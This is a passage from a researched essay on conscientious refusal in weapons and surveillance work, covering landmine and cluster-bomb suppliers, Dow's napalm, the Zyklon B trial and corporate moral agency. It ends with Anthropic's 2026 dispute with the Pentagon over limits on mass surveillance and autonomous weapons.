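The federal agency that enforces Title VII also counts moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. A lifelong secular pacifist may therefore qualify for protection. An engineer who objects to one contract because they think the war is unwise or the software will fail almost certainly would not.

That engineer would have to rely on state law, and the leading case is discouraging. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, was helping to develop a liquid diarrhoea medicine, intended partly for infants. She refused to continue because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Managers took her off the project. She considered this a demotion, resigned and sued.

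In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". The ruling was an advance for employees, but Pierce, a doctor who had refused to work on a medicine, lost her case. The court said the mandate had to come from a source such as a statute, regulation or court decision, though a professional code of ethics might sometimes suffice. It found a doctor's duty to avoid harm too general, especially because the company still needed government permission to test the medicine on people. The judges also feared that research would become unmanageable if any one doctor could halt it on grounds of conscience.

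The decision binds only New Jersey's courts, and states differ on this question. But its reasoning works against weapons engineers everywhere, because the government has usually approved the weapon and is paying for it. Professional codes help only a little. A joint code from two associations of computing professionals, quoted by Bowyer, allows engineers to approve software only if they have good grounds to think it safe, and forbids managers to punish people for "expressing ethical concerns about a project". A judge might give weight to the safety rule if a manager ordered an engineer to certify a system that had failed its tests. But neither rule clearly lets an engineer refuse to build a lawful weapon that works.

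Employees who believe a system does not work may be safer reporting the problem than refusing the assignment. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who tell the right officials about lawbreaking, gross waste or serious danger on a contract. Nira Schwartz accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating how well its missile defence software could tell warheads from decoys. One Pentagon investigator strongly agreed with her, while a review team thought the software worked if the Pentagon had correctly predicted the enemy's warheads and decoys. Her case shows that such claims are hard to prove, but a court can examine them as well as the employee's conscience.

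American law therefore gives the least help to someone who, like Wiener, accepts that a weapon is legal and effective but thinks it wrong for secular reasons. Unless that belief is deep enough to count as religious, the employee can usually only ask for other work or quit. Wiener, Parnas and most of the SDI signers could refuse more safely because their university posts did not depend on the project.

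### When employees changed the policy

Polaroid's staff changed company policy by reaching customers and the press, even though the company could easily replace a chemist. Polaroid was vulnerable to this pressure because it sold mostly to the public and had little business in South Africa to lose. Google's employees had more bargaining power when they pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018, because skilled AI researchers were scarce. The technology workers who signed letters about military AI in 2026 could hope for similar influence for the same reason.

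The East Kilbride workers stopped the work on Chile's engines without ever persuading Rolls-Royce to stop working for Chile. They succeeded because Chile could not send the engines elsewhere and because a whole workforce with a strong union was hard to dismiss. Physicists who refused SDI money had neither advantage. The Pentagon did not need any particular department and could turn to engineers, companies and its own laboratories.

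People who resign alone usually change only their own jobs, and they may make the weapon slightly more likely by leaving its supporters in charge. Parnas complained that every member of the SDI panel stood to profit if the programme continued. After he resigned, the remaining members told the Pentagon that the software was feasible.

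## Why did some companies stop making parts for landmines and cluster bombs?

An antipersonnel mine lies in or on the ground and explodes when someone steps on it or pulls its tripwire. It stays dangerous until somebody finds and destroys it. A cluster bomb opens in the air and scatters many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later.

No American company built a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon hired a large manufacturer, which bought parts from many other companies, and workers often assembled the mines in Army-owned factories run by contractors. Many of the parts were resistors, diodes and other components also used in pagers and refrigerators. Their makers sold them by the million, sometimes through distributors, so a company's parts could end up in mines without its managers knowing.

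### Tracing the parts

Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 American companies that had worked on antipersonnel mines, their parts or the systems that scatter them. The Pentagon had acknowledged only 21 suppliers.

The best evidence came from a 1993–95 lawsuit involving Accudyne, which built mines in Wisconsin. The court papers included Accudyne's invoices, which listed its suppliers and the mine each part was for. One showed that 6,005 resistor networks from the electronics maker Allen-Bradley arrived in April 1990 for the Volcano mine. The researchers also filed freedom-of-information requests and bought access to a database of federal contracts. The database usually didn't separate antipersonnel mines from antitank mines, which the campaign did not target, so its dollar figures overstate the business in dispute.

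As well as investigating the companies, Human Rights Watch chaired the steering committee of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that planned to stigmatise them. Human Rights Watch wrote to each company, warning that the coalition would publicise its name and asking it to renounce any future work on antipersonnel mines. Seventeen companies did so, seventeen declined in writing, and thirteen sent no written reply.

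Alliant Techsystems, Accudyne's parent, had the most to lose. It had won about $336 million in mine contracts between 1985 and 1995. Its chief executive, Richard Schwartz, called it irresponsible to blame companies like his for the world's landmine problems. Alliant made mines that destroyed themselves after a set time, usually within two days. His defence is partly persuasive, since most victims were civilians hurt after the fighting had ended, but it depends on the timers working, and the mines could still hurt a civilian who walked through on the first day.

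Quantic Industries, which made mine components, said these were political decisions, much as Dow's chairman had said about napalm. General Electric wrote that it knew of no "active" mine contracts and would not discuss the past or the future. The Italian mine maker Tecnovar had told the researchers that General Electric's subsidiaries supplied it with plastic and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines between 1979 and 1993.

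Some companies refused to publicly renounce mines even though they had apparently left the business. AAI Corporation wrote that it did not make mines or intend to, then asked not to appear on the list of companies that had renounced them. Raytheon said it did not generally make formal renunciations, even of businesses it had left. Both were defence contractors, and a public promise might have annoyed their main customer. The number of pledges therefore understates how many companies had stopped, and it is little evidence of which ones objected to mines.

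### Motorola

Motorola was the first company to renounce making landmine parts. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla unscrewing the cap of a Chinese mine, which had a Motorola chip inside. The company began investigating its exports and talking to campaigners. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its components were also in two American mines, Volcano and Gator, and an internal audit confirmed this.

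By mid-July Motorola had told its employees that it would "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine. It sent a 40-page guide to its plants in the United States and abroad.

The words "knowingly" and "intended" make this a promise about Motorola's conduct, not about where every chip ends up. A maker of general-purpose electronics can search its sales records for known mine contractors and refuse their orders. It can also ask other buyers what they are building and require distributors to do the same. These checks become less reliable each time a part changes hands. A chip in a Chinese mine may have passed through several traders, any of whom could have lied, as Polaroid's distributor in South Africa did.

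Vishay Intertechnology, another electronics company on the list, declined, saying that a promise would be "pointless" because in many cases it knew neither the final customer nor the use. Vishay could not monitor how every resistor was used, but Motorola's wording required only that a company act on what it knew or could reasonably find out. Several companies that first denied any involvement found evidence of it when they checked their own files.

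A company can control the use of a part much more easily when it makes the part to order. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota company, moulded parts for Accudyne. Its president, Marlene Messin, wrote that the company would stop making them and return the tooling. Accudyne would then have had to find another moulder.

Embarrassment played a part in Motorola's decision, since American public television had broadcast the Cambodian footage in January 1996. But the company did more than it needed to do to end the bad publicity. It could have blamed a trader for the Chinese mine and said nothing about the American ones. Its pledge also went beyond government policy. President Bill Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines but reserved the right to produce self-destructing ones, which Motorola's pledge did not exempt. The trade newspaper *Electronic Engineering Times*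 praised the company but predicted that critics would accuse it of judging its customers' morals.

### What the pledges cost, and how long they could last

Many of the other companies that renounced mines copied Motorola's wording, and the smaller ones seemed to treat Motorola as a moral leader. Its example also made the decision safer for little-known suppliers, because they could point to a famous company that had done the same.

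Most of the companies gave up little by stopping. Human Rights Watch found no American company that earned a significant share of its income from mines. The last contracts ended in late 1996, and the Pentagon planned no purchases until at least 2004, so the companies were mostly promising not to return to a market that had closed. Plastic Products may have been an exception, because it wrote to Human Rights Watch in September 1996, when Accudyne still wanted its parts.

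Outside pressure explains at least one pledge better than conscience does. Dyno Nobel, an explosives company, first said it might supply mine components again in legitimate circumstances. The Norwegian government owned most of its parent company and had banned mine production in Norway. Norwegian journalists asked the government whether an American subsidiary could get around the ban, and within days Dyno Nobel promised never to make mine components.

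After 1997 the campaign won over few of the remaining companies. Human Rights Watch's 2000 follow-up, *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, counted 19 companies that had renounced the work in 1996 and 1997. The group wrote again to 27 that had not, and only Quantic changed its position. The threat of bad publicity seems to have persuaded companies that had little reason to resist, while General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant held out.

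The pledges were also vulnerable to changes of ownership. Hughes Aircraft renounced mines in August 1996, and the next year Raytheon, which had declined to make the same pledge, bought Hughes's defence business. In 1998 Vishay bought control of Siliconix, a California chipmaker that had also made the pledge. Motorola later spun off its chip divisions. A letter to a campaign group did not oblige a new owner to keep the old policy. By 2000 the Pentagon had still placed no order that would have tested the promises.

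### Textron leaves a shrinking market

Textron, a Rhode Island aerospace company, made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb whose submunitions used sensors to find vehicles. According to the campaign site Stop Explosive Investments, Textron supplied more than 7,900 of the bombs, mainly to the US Air Force. The site also lists reported sales to countries including Turkey, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia.

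The United States never joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans cluster bombs. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International found that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia had used Textron's cluster bombs in Yemen. On May 27, 2016, the US government suspended further transfers of the bombs to Saudi Arabia, citing concern about their use in or near civilian areas. On June 16, the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to put the suspension into law by 216 votes to 204.

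On August 30 Textron announced that it would stop making cluster bombs. According to Abramson and Jensen in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, the company told financial regulators in a filing that it was stopping because orders had fallen and the "current political environment" made it hard to get the government approvals that sales required. It planned to end production by March 2017 and expected to cut jobs.

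A Textron spokesman told the news agency AFP that the bomb was "smart, reliable" and complied with American law, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). The company did not claim to have changed its mind about the weapon. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2016) called the treaty banning cluster bombs crucial to the decision, "even if Textron will never admit it".

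The two explanations are compatible. The convention shrank the market by barring member countries from buying cluster bombs, and it probably made the remaining sales easier for members of Congress to oppose. Textron's managers could respond to both without sharing the moral objection. If the Air Force had placed a large new order in 2016, Textron would probably have filled it.

Investors probably mattered less. Some banks and pension funds refuse to hold shares in companies that make certain weapons. Norway's government pension fund excluded Textron in early 2009, but the company kept making the bomb for another seven years. PAX, a Dutch peace group that lobbied investors to sell, found that financial institutions still had nearly $12.5 billion invested in Textron. That figure covers the whole company, which also made Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, but it shows that most investors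 were far from a boycott. PAX thought financial pressure had influenced the decision, though it had an obvious interest in believing that its lobbying had worked.

Orbital ATK, the other remaining American producer of cluster bombs, also declared that it had stopped making them, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Orbital ATK was the successor to Alliant Techsystems, which had refused to renounce mines two decades earlier.

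Elsewhere, companies have usually stopped when their governments did. UN News (2025) reported that of the 18 countries that have ended production of cluster munitions, all but Argentina have joined the convention banning them. The treaty may not be the only cause, since governments that had already lost interest in the weapon were probably more willing to sign. But the end of production follows national borders so closely that individual companies' consciences can explain very little of it.

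### When governments changed their minds

On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty that December. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on February 20, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five cited regional security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the mine treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, though the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow that.

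The treaty still has 162 members, but two of the countries that left are planning to make mines again. Finland had stopped making them by 1997, well before it joined. It now plans to buy a million Finnish-made mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). In Poland, the manufacturer Belma wants to make millions of mines, and by July 2026 the army was consulting possible suppliers, as Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają* reported. Poland may also export mines to Ukraine, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams.

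Cluster munitions are returning mainly in countries that never joined the convention. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the US Department of Defense, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. The United States also appears to plan to resume its own production, and Mines Action Canada (2026) lists Poland and Romania among the countries with new production. Textron's exit therefore delayed American purchases of new cluster weapons but did not end them, although the Israeli weapon is different from the one Textron made.

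Investors have limited influence over Belma and the Israeli contractor Tomer because both are state-owned, Belma through Poland's defence group. Exclusion rules could matter more to private companies that sell them parts. In June 2025, when the European Commission proposed easing the financing of defence companies, it kept antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions on its list of prohibited weapons. Finnish law would now let a fund invest in a private Finnish mine producer, unless the fund's other rules specifically exclude mine makers.

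Refusal was easier in the 1990s because a widely shared norm against landmines reduced the number of customers and meant that small companies weren't refusing alone. A Finnish company that turned down mine work today would be opposing its own government while its country prepared for a possible Russian attack. That is closer to Dow's position in 1967 than to Motorola's in 1996. Companies that had refused mainly because everyone else did would have little reason to continue, so those that still refuse are more likely to do so out of conviction.

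Campaigners seem to have recognised that governments, rather than companies, now make the decision. They wrote to component makers in 1996, but in October 2026 opponents of the Finnish and Polish mine purchases wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers, according to *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026).

Suppliers in countries that remain in the treaties can still cite the law when they refuse to make parts, because both treaties forbid members to help anyone else make the weapons. A German chipmaker that refused to supply parts for a Finnish mine would be obeying German law and would not need to give a moral reason. How strictly governments will enforce this is uncertain. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to deliver nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, held in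 Turkey, to Ukraine. Handicap International notes that the private companies due to handle the delivery include a Bulgarian company, although Bulgaria belongs to the convention banning cluster munitions.

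## Should a supplier decide how a government uses what it buys?

Most companies that refused weapons or surveillance work could not cite a treaty or law that banned it. Their own government considered the work lawful and wanted it done, so they had to explain why they put their judgment ahead of the government's.

### The democratic objection

Voters choose a government partly to decide how to defend the country, and they do not choose its suppliers. Dow's chairman relied on this argument in the 1960s when he said that his company supplied the military and did not make policy. Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, described a similar case against Anthropic, without endorsing it, while discussing the company's dispute with the Pentagon (EconTalk, 2026). According to that argument, the Pentagon is responsible for keeping Americans safe, and a private company "shouldn't be able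 to dictate" what it does.

The objection applies whether or not the company is right. The power that lets an admired firm refuse to help with surveillance would also let another firm refuse to arm an ally because the ally's enemy is a large customer. Voters can eventually remove a government that makes a bad decision about defence, but they cannot remove a chief executive.

Roberts's guest, Dean Ball, had been the main drafter of the Trump administration's plan for AI. He accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably ask for "all lawful use" of a product, but he was alarmed by the punishment of a company that refused. He argued that if the government sets out to destroy a supplier for rejecting its terms, that is "a kind of usurpation of private property".

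Much of the democratic objection doesn't apply to a company that declines a sale, because the government remains free to pursue its policy and look for another supplier. Neither is ordinarily obliged to do business with the other. The exception is a compulsory order, such as one under the Defense Production Act. A company that defies a valid order is overriding Congress, so the objection applies fully.

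Use restrictions are harder to defend this way, because the supplier takes the government's money and keeps some say over how the government uses the product. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a product whose maker could object halfway through an operation. Ball replied that "all lawful use" is an odd term, and that a contract for a missile does not contain it. But a missile contract hardly needs the term, because once the military has bought the missile, it can fire it at any lawful target without asking the manufacturer. The better reply to the commander is that the military can reject a restriction before it signs.

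### Lawful uses that may still be wrong

The value of a promise to stay within the law depends on the law and the people interpreting it. Ball thought the administration meant to decide for itself what was lawful until a court stopped it. Even when officials interpret the law honestly, it may permit things legislators never considered.

His example was weather apps, many of which track a phone's location and sell the data. In much of national security law, buying that data does not count as surveillance. This mattered less when piecing together one person's life took an analyst so long that agencies did it only for important targets. AI could do the same work on millions of people.

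Stephanie Pell, a specialist in surveillance law, pointed out in Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026) that American law limits the data intelligence agencies may collect about Americans but does not stop them from buying the same data from brokers. A buyer can sometimes identify the people in supposedly anonymous records. She also warned that "mass domestic surveillance" has no fixed legal meaning, so an official could deny conducting it while analysing the movements of a whole city. If a company bans it without defining it, the customer cannot be sure what it has agreed to.

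A company can accept that elected governments make the law and still think a lawful use of what it sells is wrong. That judgment gives it a reason not to take part, but not a right to stop the government from going ahead.

### Would somebody else do it anyway?

Critics sometimes call refusal a private veto over national defence, and sometimes call it pointless because another company will do the work. Either criticism can be true, but it is hard for both to be true of the same refusal. Henry Ford's refusal to build the Merlin engine was not a veto, because Packard could build it. When a supplier has no competitor, its refusal is something like a veto and therefore not pointless.

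Anthropic was somewhere in between. In March 2026 Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems, but Ball said that OpenAI already had an agreement in principle to provide its own. Any veto Anthropic had was therefore likely to be temporary. The objection is strongest before a replacement is available, especially if soldiers already rely on the product. A sole supplier that withdraws suddenly can put people in danger, and it should at least allow time for a replacement. A company is much less to blame for refusing if it stated its limits before anyone depended on it.

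The claim that somebody else will do it is old. In the eighteenth century, British merchants traded guns for enslaved people on the West African coast. When people asked whether this might arm Britain's enemies, the answer was that the French or someone else would sell the guns if Britain did not, as the historian Priya Satia explains in Smithsonian magazine's *How British Gun Manufacturers Changed the Industrial World Lock, Stock and Barrel*. French merchants could have said the same about the British, and if the excuse worked for every seller, nobody would be responsible for the trade.

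Still, a company that cares about results has to consider who would likely replace it. By Ball's account, OpenAI's agreement did not contain the protections Anthropic had sought. OpenAI planned to rely on technical safeguards, such as a system that could recognise and refuse requests for mass surveillance. If those safeguards work badly, Anthropic's refusal may have left the public with less protection than a compromise would have, but the public may have lost little if they work well.

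### Samuel Galton and the Quakers

Samuel Galton Junior belonged to the biggest gunmaking family in Britain and was a Quaker, a member of a largely pacifist Christian movement. In 1790 the Quakers' national gathering told local meetings to reason lovingly with anyone who made or sold "Instruments of War" and to disown those who would not stop. Galton's local meeting appointed members to visit him and his father in 1795, according to Central England Quakers' *From the Archives* (2018), which quotes the minutes. His father gave up the business that summer. Galton kept it, and in January 1796 he gave the meeting his reasons.

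Some of Galton's arguments were practical. His family had made guns for 70 years without a complaint from the Quakers, and all his capital was in the business. But he also argued that everyone took part in war. According to the statistician Karl Pearson's summary in *The Ancestry of Francis Galton*, he said that to be consistent, no Quaker should pay taxes to a government that prepared for war. Quakers also kept their money in banks with close ties to gunmakers and bought sugar and cotton that slaves had produced, according to *Empire of Guns*, Ingle's (2019) review of Satia's book about the Galtons.

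Galton also did not accept that a maker was responsible for how customers used a product. *Empire of Guns (review)* (Garrison and Garrison, 2019) quotes him asking whether the farmer who grew barley was to blame for drunkenness, and "upon this Principle, who would be innocent?"

The meeting replied in February that it could not "admit his arguments as substantial". It would no longer accept his money while he made weapons, and in August 1796 it disowned him. In its minutes, the meeting called gunmaking inconsistent with Quaker principles but did not answer his point about taxes in detail.

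Satia came to think that Galton was right about Birmingham, where it would have been hard to run any industrial business without contributing to war. She is probably right about the economy, but it does not follow that all contributions are equally bad. Taxpayers must pay by law, and their money also supports courts and roads, whereas Galton chose his trade. His comparison with barley also fails, because drunkenness is a misuse of beer, but killing people is one of the main reasons armies buy muskets.

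Galton did not apply his own argument consistently. Ingle notes that Galton strongly supported a boycott of goods produced by slaves. He must have thought it worthwhile to give up one kind of complicity even though he could not escape every kind, and the Quakers were asking him to do the same with guns.

His charge that they had drawn an arbitrary line has more force, but the 1790 instruction also warned members against lending money for war or hiring out ships. The meeting was less careful about enforcing its line. Galton kept attending worship and contributing to a Quaker school, and less than ten years after disowning him the meeting accepted his donation to enlarge its burial ground. He left the gun trade in 1804, and the Quakers later took him back.

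Galton's complaint also applies to a company that refuses to make one weapon while paying taxes and selling the military ordinary software. The company can give the same answer, that it can have a good reason to refuse the work that contributes most directly to a harm it can foresee, even if it isn't innocent of everything else.

### What the Zyklon B court had to decide

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm that supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS had used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. The men were charged with supplying it "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used", according to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial.

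The court had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. The third point was the hardest to establish. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had seen a travel report in which Bruno Tesch, the owner, recorded advising the German military on killing Jews with the gas. He said he had made a note of the report but burnt the note the next day. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was being used on human beings. Tesch denied both accounts.

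The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, thought the strongest part of the case was that Tesch seemed too competent not to know about his own firm's deliveries, which by early 1944 came to nearly two tons of gas a month for Auschwitz. Defence lawyers argued that the size of the orders proved nothing, because killing people took far less gas than killing insects. There was no direct evidence that Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, knew how the SS was using the gas. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

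The court acquitted the third man, Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior technician. The judge advocate had told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he was not guilty, however much he knew. This suggests that an engineer who learns about a crime but has no control over the sale does not share the owner's legal guilt.

Tesch's lawyer also argued, unsuccessfully, that supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime. After the verdict he pleaded, again without success, that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. The West African gun merchants had made the same argument.

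The Tesch case does not apply to ordinary arms sales. The SS was murdering prisoners, so a supplier who knew that was an accessory to a crime. A company that sells missiles to an army fighting within the laws of war is not assisting a crime, even though it knows the missiles will kill people. Most suppliers also know only that a customer might misuse a weapon someday, and the charge against Tesch required much more knowledge than that. It is harder to judge a supplier who strongly suspects a crime but avoids asking questions, and the court set no clear standard for this because it gave no reasons for its verdicts.

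The trial rules out the most sweeping version of the democratic objection, that how a product is used is solely the government's business. A supplier can reasonably give an elected government more benefit of the doubt than the SS deserved, but a company that knowingly supplied the means of murder would not be excused because its customer was elected.

### Whose conscience does a company have?

If companies share responsibility for what they sell, that responsibility might belong to the company itself or only to the people in it. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation could be a moral agent in its own right. According to lecture notes from Youngstown State University, he starts from the premise that anyone accountable for an event must have caused it by doing something intentionally. To be accountable, a corporation must therefore be capable of intentions that are not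 just those of particular members.

French thought a corporation could have reasons of its own because of its internal decision structure, meaning its chain of responsibility and the rules for turning members' votes and signatures into a company decision. Suppose three directors vote to stop selling a chemical to weapons makers, one out of pacifism, one out of fear of lawsuits and one to please a colleague. If the board adopts the policy because it is wrong to help make nerve gas, that is the company's reason, even though only one of the three directors voted for it on those grounds.

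John Danley replied that only beings with minds and bodies can intend anything, so responsibility ends with individuals. According to notes on his argument, also from Youngstown State University, a company's formal structure often does not describe how it really makes decisions. Another critic, Manuel Velasquez, wrote a 1983 paper titled "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do". These critics seem to be in the minority, since Miyasaka's Japanese-language survey lists many more writers who lean towards some form of corporate moral agency.

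French's account explains how a policy can outlast the people who wrote it, which is useful when a company has to keep a promise for decades. But it seems to give little reason to respect a company's conscience as we respect a person's. We respect an individual's conscience largely because acting against it would seriously harm that person, and it is hard to see how a decision structure could suffer such harm. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court also justified protecting a company's religion by pointing to the people who owned it. A company's claim of conscience probably deserves respect for the sake of its people, who may disagree with one another.

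The economist Milton Friedman thought a company's owners should prevail. *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (Friedman, 1970) describes an executive as the owners' employee, whose duty is to run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". Friedman argued that an executive who gave up profit for a social cause was spending other people's money, and was in effect taxing them without having been elected. He accused businessmen who talked about social conscience of preaching "pure and unadulterated socialism". He treated sole proprietors differently because they give up their own money, and the same reasoning would apply to Ladar Levison, who closed Lavabit.

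Friedman's argument is a serious problem for a chief executive who turns down a large military contract on personal principle. But it is weaker than it first appears, because Friedman allowed for ethical custom and for owners who want something besides profit. The argument also applies to executives who accept such contracts.

### Dow's shareholders and napalm

The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights group in the health professions, received five shares of Dow stock as a gift. In March 1968 it asked Dow to let shareholders vote on selling napalm only to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on people. The Pentagon could hardly have accepted such a use restriction. The next year the group proposed that Dow stop making napalm, while acknowledging that this rule would be subject to the Defense Production Act.

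Dow refused to put the proposal to shareholders. It argued that choosing products and customers was ordinary business for managers, and that the group was promoting a general political cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, allowed Dow to exclude the proposal.

The group sued, and in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970) a federal appeals court in Washington sided with it. Judge Edward Tamm pointed out that a company using both of Dow's arguments could exclude almost any proposal as either too specific or too general. He was more troubled that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they made napalm in spite of business considerations, because they thought it was right. Tamm wrote that managers had no legitimate power to run large companies as "personal satrapies implementing personal political or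 moral predilections".

Friedman's essay appeared two months later. Haan (2019), in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, reads it as part of a business backlash against activist shareholders. Yet Friedman's principle that managers may not spend the owners' money to follow their own consciences supports Tamm's criticism of Dow, because it applies to a patriotic decision to keep selling as much as to a pacifist decision to stop. Complying with the government can also be a moral choice, and shareholders may disagree with it.

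Tamm sent the case back to the SEC rather than ordering a vote, and the SEC appealed. Dow then let shareholders vote on the proposal in May 1971, and less than 3 percent of those voting supported it. In January 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case because the vote had left nothing to decide. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, as he had in *Gillette*. He thought society should hold companies with so much power to a higher standard than the "morals of the marketplace".

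The vote is poor evidence of what shareholders would have wanted in 1968, because Dow had stopped making napalm two years before they voted. Haan thinks public controversy and the shareholder campaign almost certainly influenced Dow's exit, which came around the time of its 1969 annual meeting. But the SEC had already let Dow keep the proposal off that meeting's ballot, so the timing is weak evidence that the campaign influenced the exit.

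Even so, such a wide margin suggests that companies will seldom refuse if they leave the decision to shareholders. An executive who wants to set limits can answer Friedman better if the company publishes those limits early, so that people know about them when they buy shares. Neither Friedman nor Tamm gave a say to the people attacked with napalm.

### Leaving it to the legislature

Pell called the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon "a terrible way to make public policy". She wanted Congress to set the rules for AI in surveillance and weapons, whoever won in court. Legislation is the most attractive answer to the democratic objection, since an elected body would decide after hearing from both soldiers and critics. It also deals with substitution, because a statute can bind the agency whichever supplier it uses, while a company's restriction binds only one supplier and lapses with the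 contract.

But legislatures often have not acted. The NSA and its predecessors copied Americans' telegrams for 30 years before Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Telephone companies helped with warrantless wiretapping after 2001, and Congress eventually protected them from lawsuits. Ball and Pell both thought the law had failed to address bought location data. Legislators may not know about a secret programme, and those who do may prefer not to take responsibility for it. A supplier that waits for them to act could spend years helping with something they would have forbidden.

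When the law doesn't address a use, a supplier has good reason to keep its own limits and to tell legislators what its product can do, since it may know this better than they do. Its position is weaker once legislators have openly debated a particular use and allowed it. It can still refuse to do that work, as a pacifist can refuse to fight in a lawful war, but it can no longer justify the refusal as a temporary limit until Congress decides.

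## What do these cases imply for AI developers that set limits?

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's aerial surveillance program. Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and it let the Maven contract expire in 2019. Other contractors continued the work. Nobody outside Google could enforce the promises, and the company dropped both in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. That December the Pentagon announced that it would deploy Google's Gemini models.

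### Anthropic's agreement and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that were mostly undisputed.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,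 which broadly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision.

Both limits had been in the military's terms from the start, though early press coverage left this unclear. That timing supports Anthropic's claim to have acted on principle, because the company was keeping to a policy it already had.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

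Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's undersecretary, Emil Michael, traded draft contract terms for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither of the disputed uses, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. That may have been true, but the department could still have objected to promising a supplier that it would never pursue them.

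Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

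Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not use the DPA. As in the 1990 dispute over thionyl chloride, officials threatened to invoke it, and no court ruled on whether they could.

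### Two laws and two designations

A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier's products endanger security, and it excludes those products from covered government work. Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, dates from a defence law for 2011 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. No company had ever been publicly designated under it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

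The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because the company had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

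### The California ruling

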